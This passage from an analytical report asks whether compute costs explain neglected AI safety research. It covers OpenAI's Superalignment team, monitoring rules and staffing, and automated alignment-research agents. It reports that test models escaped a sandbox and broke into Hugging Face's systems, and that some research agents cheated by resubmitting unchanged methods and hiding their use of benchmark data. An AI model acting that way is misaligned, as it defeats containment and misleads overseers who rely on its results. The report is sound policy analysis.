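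The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman then returned. Another said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. Several also said that only Sutskever had enough influence in the company to get the team compute. If so, the team's share depended on internal politics as well as on the price of chips.

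The case supports the second premise, because a well-known safety team at a rich company apparently couldn't get the compute it wanted. It gives much less support to the third, because OpenAI had chips and used them for other things. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes Leike saying he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its "core priorities". Tom McGrath's account of Google, where researchers outside the main training run might get no accelerators, suggests that other teams have this problem too.

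### Monitoring after the incidents of 2026

Two years later, OpenAI greatly increased the compute it used for one kind of safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber risk.

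Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

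*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra compute. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and said its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work while many jobs waited to move to more secure systems.

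OpenAI spent more on monitoring in this period, even though chips were getting more expensive, because the incident and the test results had changed its view of the risk. This suggests that the price of compute was not the main reason for low spending on safety. In terms of the formula, K had probably gone up, but V and s had gone up more, since another break-in could do OpenAI a lot of harm.

The overhead still matters. If monitoring had added 1% instead of 20%, OpenAI might have covered every run before July. But David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before he resigned, blames the company's habit of fixing problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. His account fits the timing of the new monitoring well, although it is one former employee's view.

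Anthropic has also published a figure for safety monitoring, which Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources, depending on the task. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which applies only to the work OpenAI monitors. If that work made up 30% of everything OpenAI ran, the monitoring would use compute equal to 6% of the total. Neither figure should be treated as a late fulfilment of the 2023 Superalignment promise, because both cover monitoring of current models, while the promise was for research into controlling future ones.

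### Safety's share of staff and papers

A lack of researchers could also explain low effort on safety techniques. Mint's opinion column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources, so it probably missed some people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low, but none offered another number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Even if the true figure were three times as high, safety staff would make up about a tenth of the workforce.

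A small staff limits how much compute a safety programme can use well, but staff size isn't fully independent of compute as an explanation for neglect. Companies decide both how many safety researchers to hire and how many chips to give them. Potential recruits may also prefer teams with enough compute to test their ideas.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted published papers and found that safety made up 2% of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, 5%, or roughly 8,600, were about safety. The share for China was 1%. The observatory's definition of safety covered more than catastrophic risks, so the share for techniques such as interpretability or debate must be smaller.

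Chip design does not easily explain the difference between the two countries. The period ended before US chip export controls began, so researchers in both countries could buy the same GPUs. If the main cause were how well safety techniques suit the hardware, safety's share of research should have been similar in both. Funding, institutions and national priorities seem more likely to explain a fivefold gap. However, American researchers may have had more compute per person, and the result could depend on which papers were counted as safety research.

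The number of safety papers worldwide more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, while training a leading model became far more expensive. Rising compute costs evidently didn't stop the field from growing. They could still have influenced which topics grew, but testing that would require counting safety papers by both topic and compute needs. A low share of papers can't show neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share would be right.

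### Where the compute explanation works best

If compute is the reason safety techniques are neglected, techniques that need little compute and suit the hardware should spread, and ones that suit it badly should stall. The first prediction seems to hold for probes and classifiers, which Anthropic deployed and made much cheaper to run. But this is weak evidence, because the commercial explanation predicts the same thing. Any company prefers a safeguard that costs less, and these safeguards also protect products it sells.

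Techniques that need a lot of compute and spread anyway are more revealing. Anthropic deployed its first classifiers before it had reduced their compute overhead from nearly 24%, and Google followed its first large set of sparse autoencoders with an even larger one. Formal verification has stalled, as the compute explanation predicts, but for language models it would be held back on any chip because there is a lack of precise properties to prove.

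OpenAI's researchers suggested a weight-sparse model at GPT-3's level, which is a better example. Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is roughly 220,000 chip-hours, or $700,000 at $3.20 per hour. With 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, the sparse model would cost about $70 million to $700 million.

No ordinary university could pay that, but a company that spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 could afford the lower figure. The model would have little commercial value, since customers can already use much better ones. It could fall in the middle row of the table above, worth more to society than it costs but far less to its developer. That depends on how useful the circuits would be, which researchers still dispute even for small sparse models. Low promise could therefore be the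 reason nobody has built it.

### Automated alignment researchers

Some safety research now needs very little compute and hardly any human labour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to reduce a single fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), in a small open-weight model. There were ten faults, and the work on each went as follows:

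1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also based on Claude, checked the agent's code. It rejected methods that used benchmark questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see it before trying again.

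The score came from three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

> share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero. This makes it harder for an agent to win by training the model for a single test.

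For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

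The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after each result, while the human researchers couldn't. Each winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. The team found and excluded cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others hid their use of benchmark data.

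Even so, the price is low. An agent cost about $4 per hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. If an H200 rents for $4 per hour, five would add at most $960. The total of at most $1,920 is less than the human researchers would receive for 13 hours of work at their rate of $150 per hour. An earlier Anthropic experiment used more compute on a more open-ended safety problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

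These results partly weaken the argument that safety techniques are neglected because of compute, since they show that useful safety research can run on ordinary chips at a price a university group could pay. The setup is a small version of what Superalignment set out to build in 2023, and it works with one GPU per agent. But it covers only faults that a benchmark can measure. Superalignment was meant to handle systems whose answers people can't reliably judge, where no such benchmark exists and an agent's mistakes would be harder to notice.

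Automation could also make compute a bigger constraint. If agents can replace scarce researchers, a safety team's output will depend more on how many chips it gets. Agents can also test many more ideas if each test is short. A single pretraining run to test a data filter, like the one described earlier, uses about as many chip-hours as 32,000 half-hour trials. A company that judges its agents by how many improvements they find will tend to give them problems that suit short trials. Techniques that need a new pretraining run, or special kernels for an unusual architecture, could fall further behind even as total safety research grows.

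### Reserving a share of compute

A company could set aside part of its compute for safety research. The Superalignment promise shows that it would need to settle in advance what total the percentage applies to, how much the team gets each quarter, and who can refuse a request. If the company promised "10% of the chip-hours used for research and development in each quarter", the amount set aside would grow with the company. If it also published how many hours its safety teams requested and received, outsiders could tell whether the teams were short of chips or of projects to run on them.

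Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety research can be wasteful. A team with few good ideas would use chips that could have served customers or supported better research elsewhere. A company could reduce this waste by letting other teams borrow unused hours, provided that the safety team could reclaim them quickly. It is harder to prevent companies from relabelling product work as safety research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it is also part of making a product. A company that counted this training and its monitoring towards a 10% target could reach it without doing any more research.

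A reserved share could also depend on the level of risk. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that policymakers set risk thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move compute and staff from the risky work to research that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids imposing a burden before there is a clear reason for it. But someone would have to measure the risk correctly and in time, and a company could choose to serve more customers instead of doing more safety research.

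### Public clusters and grants

Outside researchers need another source of chips. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource is meant to give researchers more computing power. Semafor argued that such measures were far from enough and that academics needed much more funding for compute. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports outside safety researchers.

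A public cluster would help most with techniques of moderate cost. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $3.20 per hour each would cost about $28 million. In that time, the cluster could pretrain over 500 models of the size used to test the data filter, which would let universities run the repeated, controlled experiments they now often skip. But training a weight-sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would occupy the whole cluster for 2.5 to 25 years. The cluster would add little for probes and small fine-tuning experiments, because many groups can already afford them.

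Public clusters also tend to use the same GPUs as everyone else, so they make chips easier to get but no better suited to unusual methods. The amount of compute that a programme gives away doesn't show whether the programme changed what anyone studied, because a group will accept free compute for a project it was going to run anyway.

A grant programme could test the third premise by choosing a set of good applicants and giving a random half of them chip time and the other half cash of the same value. If those with cash spent most of it on chips, compute would be the main thing they lacked. If they hired people, as about half of the respondents in CSET's survey said they would do first with a bigger budget, staff would be the tighter constraint. The programme could also compare the recipients' research topics with those of equally good applicants who got nothing. If the recipients shifted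 towards techniques that need long training runs, that would be good evidence that a lack of compute had kept them from working on those techniques.

### Funding unconventional hardware

Paying for a new kind of chip makes sense only where poor hardware fit causes much of the cost, which among the techniques considered here is mainly true of weight-sparse models. A chip designed for scattered weights could speed up the main arithmetic of their training by at most three times. That would save up to two-thirds of the estimated $70 million to $700 million cost of the GPT-3-level model, or about $47 million to $470 million. Hooker gives the cost of developing a next-generation chip as $30–80 million. The savings on a single model could therefore cover the chip's development, though at the low end of the savings range they might not.

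Those savings are a best case, and the funder would also have to pay for manufacturing and software. Better training methods could cut the cost by more than the chip would, and could do so before the chip arrived. Researchers might also find that a different interpretable design, such as the parity transformer, works better.

At $3.20 per hour, the same $50 million would pay for about 15.6 million H100-hours, which is 7 to 70% of what the sparse model would need on current chips. A cautious funder would start with faster kernels and better training methods for small sparse models on existing GPUs. A special chip would become a reasonable investment if the circuits in those models proved faithful and scattered weights still accounted for much of the cost.
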